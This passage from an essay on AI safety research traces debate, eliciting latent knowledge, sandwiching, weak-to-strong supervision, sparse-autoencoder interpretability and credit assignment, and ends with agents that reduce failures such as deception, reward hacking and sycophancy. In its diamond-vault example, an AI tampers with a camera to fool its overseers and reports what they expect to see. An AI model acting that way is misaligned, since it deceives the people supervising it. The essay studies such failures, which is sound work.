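The first version of the proof was wrong. It defined stability using the chance that one subclaim is true given the others, when it should have used each subclaim's overall chance of being true. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, from two American universities, found and fixed the error and are co-authors of the July 2026 version. The correction offers some reassurance that people will check AI safety researchers' definitions in time, though nobody had yet relied on this one to supervise a dangerous system.

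The work on debate also shows that theorists outside the original group can contribute once somebody has stated the problem. There is less evidence that they would have stated the problem themselves. Irving co-wrote all three debate papers, much as Armstrong took part in most of the early formal work on shutdown. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras work at Google DeepMind, so a company did pay for much of the later theory, but they were improving an existing statement of the problem.

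### The diamond and the camera

Debate can only reveal what a debater is able to argue for. An AI system may know things that it has no reason to mention and that nobody thinks to dispute. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to report such knowledge.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Like the system in Christiano's earlier failure story, it picks plans by how good the predicted video will look to people. It may therefore pick a plan that tampers with the camera, so that the video still shows the diamond on its pedestal after the diamond is gone.

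The predictor, the part of the system that predicts the video, must represent the tampering in some form, or its prediction would be wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes people can't understand.

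Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts the information in the predictor into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person who watched the video would believe and reports it.

| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens (used in training) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view (used in training) | No | No | No |
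| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | No | Yes |

The translator and the simulator give identical answers in training, so nobody can tell from the training results which one they have. Mistakes in the training data favor the simulator. If people mislabel 10 scenes out of 1,000, the translator agrees with 99% of the labels, while the simulator copies the mistakes and agrees with all of them.

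Christiano and colleagues state the problem for the worst case. Their counterexample assumes a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. They count the counterexample against a training method even though real systems are messier. They similarly reject simply adding more cameras, because a sufficiently capable system might fool them all.

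People who had never worked with the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, could propose methods and see exactly why the methods failed. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, in the hope of penalising a simulator that gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video. Its answers then vary a great deal but reveal nothing about the diamond.

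The authors hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress or understand clearly why the problem was hard. A few years after the report, EleutherAI, another research group that took up the problem, wrote in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that there was still no surefire way to recover what a model knows.

Others would probably have discovered this problem anyway. Christiano and colleagues write that many researchers had described similar problems over the previous ten years, and claim only to have discussed the problem more precisely. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, links it to the older question of ontology identification, or how to match an AI system's concepts with a person's. It is less clear who else would have come up with the two reporters. If researchers had known about the problem for a decade without describing it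 so plainly, they may not have been close to an equally good description.

Companies meet a mild form of the problem. A chatbot acts like a human simulator when it repeats a popular misconception because its raters believe it, but an expert can catch the error. In the severe form, even the experts believe the video. A company could sell such a system for years without noticing anything wrong, so ordinary experience with products is unlikely to replace this contribution in time.

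### Experiments with a known answer

Researchers testing an oversight method need a task that the overseers can't judge, but they also need to know the right answer. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested getting around this problem with sandwiching, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes as a way to evaluate oversight proposals. The researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then compare those answers with the experts'.

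Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2022 with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long passages that participants had too little time to read in full. Participants could chat with a language model that they knew to be unreliable. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did unaided. Chatting is about the simplest method of oversight, so the result was a baseline for later methods. The model also wasn't trying to mislead anyone, unlike a dishonest debater.

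QuALITY became shared infrastructure for debate experiments, whose results haven't always agreed. A 2022 study by Alicia Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate, while Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that it made judges more accurate on the same questions. According to the 2024 paper on self-play, the later team suggested three reasons for the difference. Their judges could decide when to end the debate, could question the debaters, and couldn't read any of the story, whereas Parrish's judges could read it for a short time. Sharing a dataset made the disagreement easier to investigate because it ruled out differences in the questions as a cause.

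A second widely used dataset, GPQA, consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators hoped the questions would be hard enough for "realistic scalable oversight experiments" (quoted in *Safetywashing*, 2024). Somebody would probably have built a similar dataset soon anyway, because companies want very hard questions to measure how capable their models are. They have less reason to run the oversight experiments.

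In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human overseer with a weak AI model. They asked whether a strong model can learn to do better than the weak one that labels its training data, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. On each task, they compared the weak model's accuracy with the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels and after training on correct labels. If these were 60%, 75% and 90%, the strong model would have recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

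The strong models usually did better than their supervisors. GPT-4, supervised by a model about as capable as GPT-2, performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks when the researchers added a training term that favored GPT-4's own confident answers. The results were much weaker at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task in the study closest to how companies train their products.

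The experiment may also be too easy, because a weak model's mistakes might be hard for a strong model to imitate, so it doesn't learn them. Human mistakes may be much easier for it to predict, since it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A model that learned to reproduce human mistakes would be the human simulator again.

OpenAI released code for the method, so researchers could run smaller experiments with models anyone can download. A university group could probably have written similar code itself in a few months, but it couldn't have run the experiment on GPT-4 without OpenAI's permission.

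Both sets of experiments came from companies that train on human feedback, but the researchers already knew the earlier work, so the experiments don't show that those companies would have taken up the problem without it. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described his debate research as a "fork" of a longer-standing line of ideas and credited the 2018 debate paper in particular. "Safetywashing" reports that oversight research had attracted researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic who were involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, but few people in the wider field. If commercial experience had been enough to make people work on the problem, interest would probably have spread more widely among companies that use human ratings.

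The wider field may have been only a few years behind, because until recently most models did work that their raters could check. A company that sells an AI system to doctors or engineers will hear from them when the system makes mistakes that the raters missed, and comparing their judgments with the raters' is most of a sandwiching experiment. Such a company would probably have run one within a year or two. It would have had much less reason to study a model whose work the doctors and engineers can't check either.

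## Interpretability: a field where tools came early

People who can't judge a model's answers might still learn something from the computations that produce them. Mechanistic interpretability studies these computations, partly to try to catch models that deceive their users. Interpretability researchers began with tools for looking inside neural networks, and these tools helped them notice a problem, whereas people worried about shutdown decades before they could run experiments on it.

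### A neuron that responds to cats and cars

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described how to find out what a neuron in an image classifier responds to. The method starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the neuron's activation.

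On its own, this produces a mess of fine-grained patterns that activate the neuron but don't resemble anything recognizable. The researchers therefore shifted, rotated and resized the image a little before each change, so that only patterns that still activated the neuron in slightly different positions would remain. They also produced several images at once and rewarded differences between them, because a single image usually shows only one of the things a neuron responds to.

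For one neuron, this gave several kinds of ball, and for another, labelled 4e:55, it gave cats, foxes and cars. The three researchers concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network, and admitted that they had almost no idea which combinations of neurons would be better.

They released their code as an open-source library called Lucid. Most of its ideas were not new, since *Feature Visualization* lists ten earlier steps, beginning in 2009 and including work by several other groups. Without Lucid, another group would probably have released something similar within a year or two.

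The field had other sources for the observation about odd neurons, at least one of which came before Lucid. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a 2013 paper found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of them, and papers from 2016 and 2020 reported neurons in vision models that fire on unrelated concepts. Another 2020 paper found that neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

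Explaining why the observation mattered took longer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out a research programme based on three claims. The first is that networks are made of features, such as a curve or a dog's head, each corresponding to a neuron or a combination of neurons. The second is that the connections between features form circuits that people can understand. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

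Neurons like 4e:55, which Olah and colleagues called polysemantic, are a serious obstacle to this programme. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that connection stands for 25 possible relationships. The researchers also found a clue to where such neurons come from. One layer of the network has a neuron that identifies cars by detecting windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. They named this superposition and guessed that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

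In the terms used earlier, several people had thought of the problem by 2017, but the field did not fully discover it until 2020, when "Zoom In" named it and gave researchers a reason to care. A good tool may contribute little until somebody shows other people what to look for. The essay makes a similar point about microscopes, which scientists neglected for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one.

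### Five features in two dimensions

Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to a science without agreed methods or standards, and quoted the researcher Ian Goodfellow, who doubted that it even had the right definitions. Two papers from Anthropic, where Olah went next, supplied some definitions.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the programme to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. It described small transformers as sums of separate paths from input to output, which people could study one at a time. This worked for models made only of attention layers, which move information between words. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains that it stopped working once a model also had an ordinary layer of neurons. The framework therefore showed fairly precisely where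 superposition prevented this kind of analysis.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) then studied superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network receives a list of features, most of which are usually zero, and must compress the list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Because the researchers invented the features, they could check exactly what each network did with them.

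One of their networks has to store five features in two dimensions. If the features are active all the time, it stores only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. If the features are equally important and each is active only 5% of the time, it stores all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose that every feature is either on (1) or off (0), and call the features A to E in order around the pentagon. The network adds together the arrows of the features that are on, which gives a single point in the plane. To read a feature, it measures how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. If each arrow has a length of 1 and only A is on, the readings are:

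- 1 for A
- 0.31 for its neighbours, B and E (the cosine of 72°)
- −0.81 for C and D, on the far side (the cosine of 144°)

All the readings except A's should be zero, and the errors are called interference. The network removes the negative errors with ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. To remove the positive ones, it can lengthen the arrows and subtract a constant. If it multiplies each reading by 1.447 and subtracts 0.447 before applying ReLU, A's reading is still 1 and all the others are 0.

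So the network can store any one of five features perfectly in two numbers, but it makes errors when two are on at once. If A and B are on, both read 1.45, which is too high. If A and C are on, both read 0, while B, which lies between them and is off, reads 0.45.

How much this matters depends on how often it happens. The table compares the pentagon with storing two features exactly and guessing the average value for each of the other three. The error is the squared error summed over all five features and averaged over inputs.

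| How often each feature is on | Two or more on at once | Error with the pentagon | Error with two features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.51 | 0.75 |

The pentagon cuts the error by almost 80% when features are rare, but doubles it when each feature is on half the time. The two methods give the same error when each feature is on about a quarter of the time. In the real experiment, active features vary in strength and the network learns its own arrows, so the figures differ. Without ReLU, a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

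The earliest reference to the idea that Elhage and colleagues know of is work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. Arora's group suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses is a sum of embeddings for the separate senses. The embedding of "bank", for example, would combine one for rivers with one for money. Mathematicians working on compressed sensing had also long studied how to recover a list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. Elhage and colleagues claim to be the first to show unambiguously that neural networks store features this way.

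This makes the paper look fairly easy to replace. The mathematics was old, the odd neurons were public knowledge, and somebody had already described the mechanism for words, but nobody had combined them in the five years after "Feature Visualization". The nearest thing to a competitor was Redwood Research, which reproduced many of the experiments and published its own analysis of a slightly different toy model. Anthropic's work had inspired that analysis, so it is evidence about who could have extended the paper rather than who could have written it. Olah also co-wrote all five papers described so far.

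The formalization also left open the important question of what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and warned against settling on one too soon. Researchers can check whether a method has found the true features of a toy network, but they can't do this for a real language model because nobody knows what its true features are.

### Two papers within weeks of each other

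Elhage and colleagues proposed three approaches to superposition: training networks that don't have it, working out an ordinary network's features after training, or combining the two.

Anthropic's researchers spent a long time trying to train networks without superposition before giving up. Bricken and colleagues explain the failure using the example of a single neuron that can only be on or off. Four equally common features each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for one feature, the network predicts that word correctly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of 0.8. If it fires for two, the network always has to guess between two words, for a loss of 0.7. Training minimizes loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings even without superposition.

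Finding the features afterwards is a version of an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, tried a very simple method for it within four months of "Toy Models". Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes training a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Training penalizes the autoencoder for two things:

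- the difference between the original activations and its reconstruction of them
- the total activation of the dictionary's features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input

The three researchers tested it on artificial data with known features. To their slight surprise, it recovered those features as long as the penalty on activation stayed within a wide range, spanning almost a factor of ten. Results from a small language model were much harder to interpret, and the researchers published early so that others could build on the work.

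Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. Bricken and colleagues followed with their results on 4 October.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which anyone can download | A one-layer transformer with 512 neurons |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds | The layer of neurons |
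| Largest use of data described | About 7 million activations for the editing experiments | 8 billion activations |
| Size of dictionary | Twice the number of dimensions in the main comparison | 1 to 256 times the number of neurons |

To test whether its features made sense, Cunningham's group had GPT-4 read text that activated a feature and describe what the feature responded to. A model then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. One feature, for the letter W and words that begin with it, scored 0.55 out of 1. Another, for "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which means its description predicted activation worse than chance. On average, the features scored better than single neurons and several standard alternatives in early layers, but the advantage almost disappeared by the final layer.

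The group also tested whether the features affected the model's behavior. The model had to fill in the missing name in a sentence where Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody. The correct answer is "Bob". The researchers could change the model's answer to another name by editing the features, and they needed to edit fewer features than with a standard method of splitting up activations.

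Bricken and colleagues found features for Arabic script and for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. They also trained two transformers from different random starting points and looked for matching features. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests the features are not just an accident of one training run, though the two models had the same design and training data.

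The groups that made this discovery were not independent of each other. Sharkey was a co-author of the September paper. Trenton Bricken had commented on a draft of Conjecture's report and, according to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, had reproduced its results. Bricken's paper credits Sharkey's team with focusing on the sparse autoencoder, which was one of several approaches Anthropic had been exploring. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a member of Cunningham's group, says both teams were probably pleasantly surprised to learn what the other was doing, so they hadn't coordinated their final papers.

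A commenter on that comparison called it a period of multiple discovery in which "no one team is critical". This is true of the last step, because if either group had stopped work in the summer of 2023, the field would have had much the same result a few weeks later. Cunningham and colleagues came from small organisations and a research training programme, so replacing Anthropic's paper didn't require another large company, although nobody else matched the scale of Anthropic's experiments.

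The commenter's conclusion is much weaker for the earlier steps. Without Conjecture's report, Anthropic would probably still have arrived at something similar, since it was already trying dictionary learning, but it might have taken some months longer. Without "Toy Models", neither group would have had its reason for starting. Work from 2021 suggests what might have happened then. Zeyu Yun and colleagues had applied dictionary learning to a transformer, but Bricken and colleagues note that they looked for fewer features than the model had dimensions. Superposition implies that a model has more features than dimensions. Yun's group had most of the method but lacked the problem statement needed to work out how large the dictionary should be.

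### Tools for people outside the companies

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other people had to write their own. Cunningham and Logan Smith, who both went on to write the September 2023 paper, were among the first to reproduce the work, according to Bricken and colleagues. The published replication came with open code so that others could extend it. This code was a small piece of infrastructure, but people needed it before they could do anything with the idea.

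TransformerLens, the best-known library in the field, has a similar origin. It lets people record and edit a model's internal activations. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 framework, wrote it in 2022 after leaving Anthropic and finding that open-source software was good for running language models but poor for studying how they work. This fits the view that researchers soon build tools that are noticeably missing, though Nanda had used good private tools at Anthropic, which made the gap much easier for him to see and fill than it would have been for most people.

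SAELens, by Joseph Bloom and others, is a library for training and studying sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a website started by Johnny Lin, lets people look up features in a browser and see which text activates them. None of these projects needed a large company's computing power to start. A skilled programmer could probably have written a first version of any of them in a few months.

By contrast, few universities could have paid for Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in August 2024 for its Gemma 2 language models. Google used over a fifth as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill roughly 20,000 ordinary laptops. Even so, two months later a group led from Fudan University released Llama Scope, a collection of 256 sparse autoencoders for a model from Meta. The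 timing suggests that the Fudan group had started before Google's release. Gemma Scope therefore had a partial substitute, but both groups depended on a company's decision to release the language model itself.

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how features influence one another as a model answers a particular prompt, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work because they had no access to Claude's internals. In May, participants in Anthropic's fellows programme released an open-source version for smaller models that anyone can download. For Gemma 2, it used dictionaries from Gemma Scope, and people could explore the results on Neuronpedia. Researchers in one organisation had built on the work of at least two others, which is direct evidence that outsiders used these tools.

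People now use sparse autoencoders for many kinds of work. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, cites papers that apply them to filtering training data, searching documents, removing knowledge from a model and making it refuse requests. As with any shared tool, this doesn't show how much of the work people would have done without it.

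### When everyone uses the same method

After the 2023 papers, Olah said he was very optimistic about superposition and called it "primarily an engineering problem", according to *What are polysemantic neurons?*. Many researchers treated it as one. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), for example, cites gated, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, all 2024 and 2025 variations on the same design.

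These variations mostly keep the original goal of reconstructing activations accurately from a few features at a time. That goal is precise, but people want the features that the model itself uses, and a dictionary can meet the goal without finding them. Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". An accurate dictionary would activate both for "short". But training penalizes total activation, so the autoencoder can do better by folding the first feature into the second and activating only the second. The feature for words that begin with S then fails to activate on "short", for no obvious reason. David Chanin and colleagues reported this in 2024 and called it feature absorption. A larger dictionary or more data doesn't obviously fix it, because the autoencoder is doing what its training rewards.

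The assumption that each feature is a single direction may also be wrong in places. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which the survey cites, gives the example of some models representing the days of the week as a circle, which takes at least two dimensions.

Even the usual measures of success turned out to be unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders get broadly similar quality scores on trained transformers and on transformers with random weights. A random transformer has learned nothing, so a good score can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Bricken and colleagues had warned in 2023 that they could find no satisfactory measure of whether their autoencoder was working. "Toy Models" had left this problem open, since without known features there is nothing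 to check an autoencoder's features against.

People then began to test whether the features were useful. In notes on steering a model's behaviour, Conmy and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found that a single feature for anger worked better than an existing method, but their results for weddings were mixed. In March 2025 their team published a more serious test. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, some of which tried to get round a model's safeguards and looked different from the training examples. A linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, did better than probes built from sparse autoencoder features and needed far less compute. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

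Two benchmarks from the same spring support a cautious view. SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures and comes with more than 200 autoencoders. It shows that better results on the usual measures don't reliably make an autoencoder more useful in practice. MIB, by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, includes a test of whether a method can find where a model holds a particular piece of information. On that test, sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method trained on labelled examples did best.

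SAEBench directs researchers' attention to which sparse autoencoder is best, which helps only if a sparse autoencoder is the right tool. With MIB, researchers can easily discover if it isn't, because they can compare sparse autoencoders with other methods on the same test.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a wider change, which it called pragmatic. It would move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and work on problems that matter for safety, with tasks where it could measure progress. The same month, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a larger collection of dictionaries for its newer Gemma 3 models. The company evidently kept supplying tools for a method it had doubts about, perhaps because so many other people were using them.

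Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that detecting harmful intent is the wrong test. In 2025 Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that the method is poor at acting on known concepts but good at finding unknown ones. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must first decide what to look for. A sparse autoencoder can find concepts without labels. In one small example, Bricken and colleagues had not expected their model to distinguish between kinds of base64 text, and found out only because separate features for them appeared in the dictionary.

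This is a good reply, and it matters particularly for safety, where the worst failure may be one that nobody has thought to label. But a dictionary with thousands of features gives researchers many chances to see a pattern that isn't there, and the results on random transformers mean that a good interpretability score can't rule this out. Researchers still have to confirm each surprising feature another way, for example by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

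Researchers are still working on the method. The masked-regularization paper is one example. Another, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), tries to explain features from the model's weights and not only from the text that activates them. This addresses one of the main complaints about the method while keeping the dictionaries.

It is hard to know how much the shared tools led the field to concentrate on one method, because the early results were impressive and people might have followed them anyway. The tools also helped to expose the method's problems. A group that wants to test a sparse autoencoder can now download one instead of training it, and the critics at Google DeepMind had built the largest open collection themselves. But someone with a slightly better sparse autoencoder can use the existing libraries, feature browser and benchmark on the first day, while someone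 who thinks features are not directions at all may have to build replacements for most of these before anyone can compare the two ideas.

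## How the three kinds depend on one another and on automated research

Interpretability researchers built their shared libraries around one idea of what a feature is, which makes some questions easier to ask than others. This suggests an objection to sorting contributions into three kinds. If tools change how people state problems, and stating one problem reveals others, it may be impossible to say which kind a piece of work belongs to.

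### Whether the kinds are separate

Research on shutdown gives this objection plenty of support. Soares and colleagues set out to state a known worry precisely and found that an indifferent agent would let its own off switch break, which is hard to see until somebody writes down the agent's utility function. Biyani and colleagues wanted to build a test, but to score it they had to decide whose orders an agent should obey, a question the five requirements leave out.

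Even routine engineering involves such decisions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses plans to hand alignment research over to AI agents. An agent that attacks a model to find its failures must decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model does. The first decision is close to discovery and the last is close to formalization, although most people would call the whole job testing.

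Contributions can be sorted by what they let people do, but it makes little sense to sort researchers into discoverers, formalizers and builders, and many papers would need more than one label. A single label for Biyani and colleagues' paper, for example, would hide the fact that its shutdown test had many likely substitutes while its check on whether a request was genuine had fewer.

Some contributions can't be divided even this way. The off-switch gridworld would have been unusable without its definition of good behaviour, so the better question is who would have supplied both together.

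The objection also shows that the replaceability of one contribution can depend on another. Suppose a researcher notices a new problem while building a test. Without this researcher, somebody else would have built a similar test a year later, but with a 70% chance of missing the problem. As infrastructure, the test saves a year, but building it also led to a discovery that the field would probably have missed, at least until someone came across the problem another way. A funder who turns down the test because others will build it could lose a discovery that nobody had planned.

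### When a result needs all three

Contributions that are easy to tell apart can still be useless without one another. Suppose a result worth 1 needs a discovery, a formalization and a tool, each supplied by a different person, and nobody else could supply them. Each person's counterfactual impact is the value of the world with their contribution minus its value without it. If any one contribution were missing, there would be no result, so each person has an impact of 1, and the three impacts sum to 3 although the result is worth only 1.

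None of the three here is the least replaceable. Measuring how much each person added at the time mostly rewards whoever came last. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) gives the example of two farmers who have to move a lump of hardened magma that neither can lift alone. The first to arrive moves nothing, and the second seems to do all the work. Similarly, a funder who counted results after each step would give the toolmaker all the credit.

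The Shapley value divides credit by averaging what each contributor would have added across every order in which the contributors could have arrived. When a result needs all three contributors, whoever arrives last completes it. Three people can arrive in six orders, and each comes last in two of them, so each gets a third of the credit.

Now let a second group be ready to build the same tool. The four contributors can arrive in 24 orders:

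- The discoverer completes the result in 10 of them: the 6 in which the discoverer comes last, and the 4 in which the discoverer comes third, after the formalizer and one of the builders. That gives the discoverer 10/24, or 5/12.
- The formalizer gets 5/12 for the same reason.
- Each builder completes the result in only 2 orders, those in which the discoverer and the formalizer come first and the other builder comes last. That gives each builder 2/24, or 1/12.

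The shares still sum to 1. The counterfactual impacts are now 1 for the discoverer, 1 for the formalizer and 0 for each builder, since the other would have supplied the tool. The tool still has value, because there would be no result if neither had built it.

| Groups able to build the tool | Discoverer's share | Formalizer's share | Each builder's share | All builders together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
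| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 42% | 42% | 8% | 17% |
| 10 | 49% | 49% | 0.15% | 1.5% |

The same calculation applies to contributions other than tools. If two people were ready to formalize the problem and only one could build the tool, the formalizers would get 1/12 each. In a similar example from Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values* (2019), three equally good applicants want a job worth 100. The organisation that created the job gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.33.

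Sempere argues that people should try to maximize their Shapley value, because people who each maximize their counterfactual impact can end up with a worse result. In one of his examples, twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Each person's counterfactual impact from joining is 100, so they all join and produce 100 in total, when the separate projects would have produced 200. The Shapley value of joining is only 5 each, so people maximizing it would choose the separate projects.

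This is a good reason for groups to plan together, but a Shapley share is a poor guide for someone who already knows what others will do. If another group is certain to build the tool, building it again adds nothing, so a share of 1/12 is no reason to do it. If both groups reason this way, however, they face the volunteer's dilemma again. Côté and Steuwer add that working out Shapley values takes far more information about aid projects than anyone has. The same is surely true of research, where people rarely know who else was ready to contribute.

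A researcher choosing what to work on could instead estimate how likely others are to supply each missing piece. Suppose there is a 90% chance that others will notice a problem, a 50% chance that they will then formalize it and a 20% chance that they will then build the tool. The chance of a result is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9%. Guaranteeing the discovery raises this to 10%, guaranteeing the formalization raises it to 18%, and guaranteeing the tool raises it to 45%. If a result needs all three pieces and they take the same effort, the best one to supply is the one others are least likely to.

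Real contributions are rarely this dependent on one another. A warning can lead a company to delay a release before anyone has formalized the problem, and interpretability tools were useful before anyone had explained superposition. In such cases, the impacts sum to less than 3, and some of the credit belongs to one contributor alone.

### How the size of a field matters

The chance that someone else will supply a piece depends partly on how many people are working on related problems. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe. Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that such counts were too low because they left out academics whose ordinary research might help.

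He put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000 and estimated what share of their work was relevant to controlling very capable AI. Relevant work could come from research on making AI more capable that also helps with short-term safety, or from research that is about short-term safety from the start. Some of each also helps in the long term.

Leech's formula adds the contributions from capabilities work and short-term safety work. For illustration, suppose 80% of academic work is on capabilities and 5% is on short-term safety, 5% of the capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety, and 20% of short-term safety work carries over to the long term. The relevant share is then 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 1.8%, which is 1,620 of 90,000 academics. Leech assumed that their work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, so they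 are equivalent to 324 people working on it directly. For comparison, he counted 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion.

Leech had little confidence in his exact numbers, and his critics mostly disputed the discount. Buck Shlegeris thought alignment probably needed focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would contribute little to its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work by value, which would require a discount of about 97.5% on the illustrative figures above. He still gave Leech's view of the relative contributions about a 30% chance of being right.

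The discount may differ between the kinds, which a single number would not show. Leech's examples of useful academic work include adversarial training and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. They are mostly methods and formal models that people developed for other reasons. He considered two pieces of work from 2019, by people focused on safety, more significant. One was about mesa-optimisers, the possibility that training produces a model with a goal of its own, and its main contribution was to pose a problem. Another commenter suggested separating work that improves the wider field, including its general tools, from work on the problem itself. So a large neighbouring field might make infrastructure much easier to replace without doing the same for discovery.

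The field has grown a great deal since then. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose about 20-fold in three years. Whether this growth makes discoveries easier to replace depends on where the newcomers look. If each of 5 people has a 1% chance of noticing a particular problem in a year, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 5%. With 100 people searching independently, the chance rises to about 63%, but it stays near 5% if the other 95 look only where the first 5 have looked.

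Transformer describes a field closer to the second case than its size suggests. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area share funders, offices and friends, and research concentrates on a few subjects. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Such rediscovery is direct evidence that those methods had substitutes, but much weaker evidence about problems that nobody in the group is looking for.

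### Visible failures and access to models

Growth matters less for discovery once a system visibly fails, because customers and engineers can see the failure too. Tests also become easier to build, as they did for shutdown. Formalization may change least, because an example of a failure doesn't settle what a solution has to achieve.

That assumes people can examine the system, which outsiders often can't. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. Access varies inside companies too, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

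A company's employees may also be unable to publish what they notice. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of research papers affected which projects people were willing to start, since they might not get permission to release the results. Several employees can therefore easily find a problem that stays hidden from the rest of the field.

### Ten failures that people chose

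AI systems now do some of the work, which may change the effort each kind of contribution takes by different amounts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten failures to reduce, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The three researchers chose all ten because they were already widely studied and might plausibly appear in a deployed model. They also chose the measures, mostly public benchmarks that other people had built.

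For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents could see one another's results, but not the test questions or an extra benchmark that the researchers had held back. The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on that hidden benchmark.

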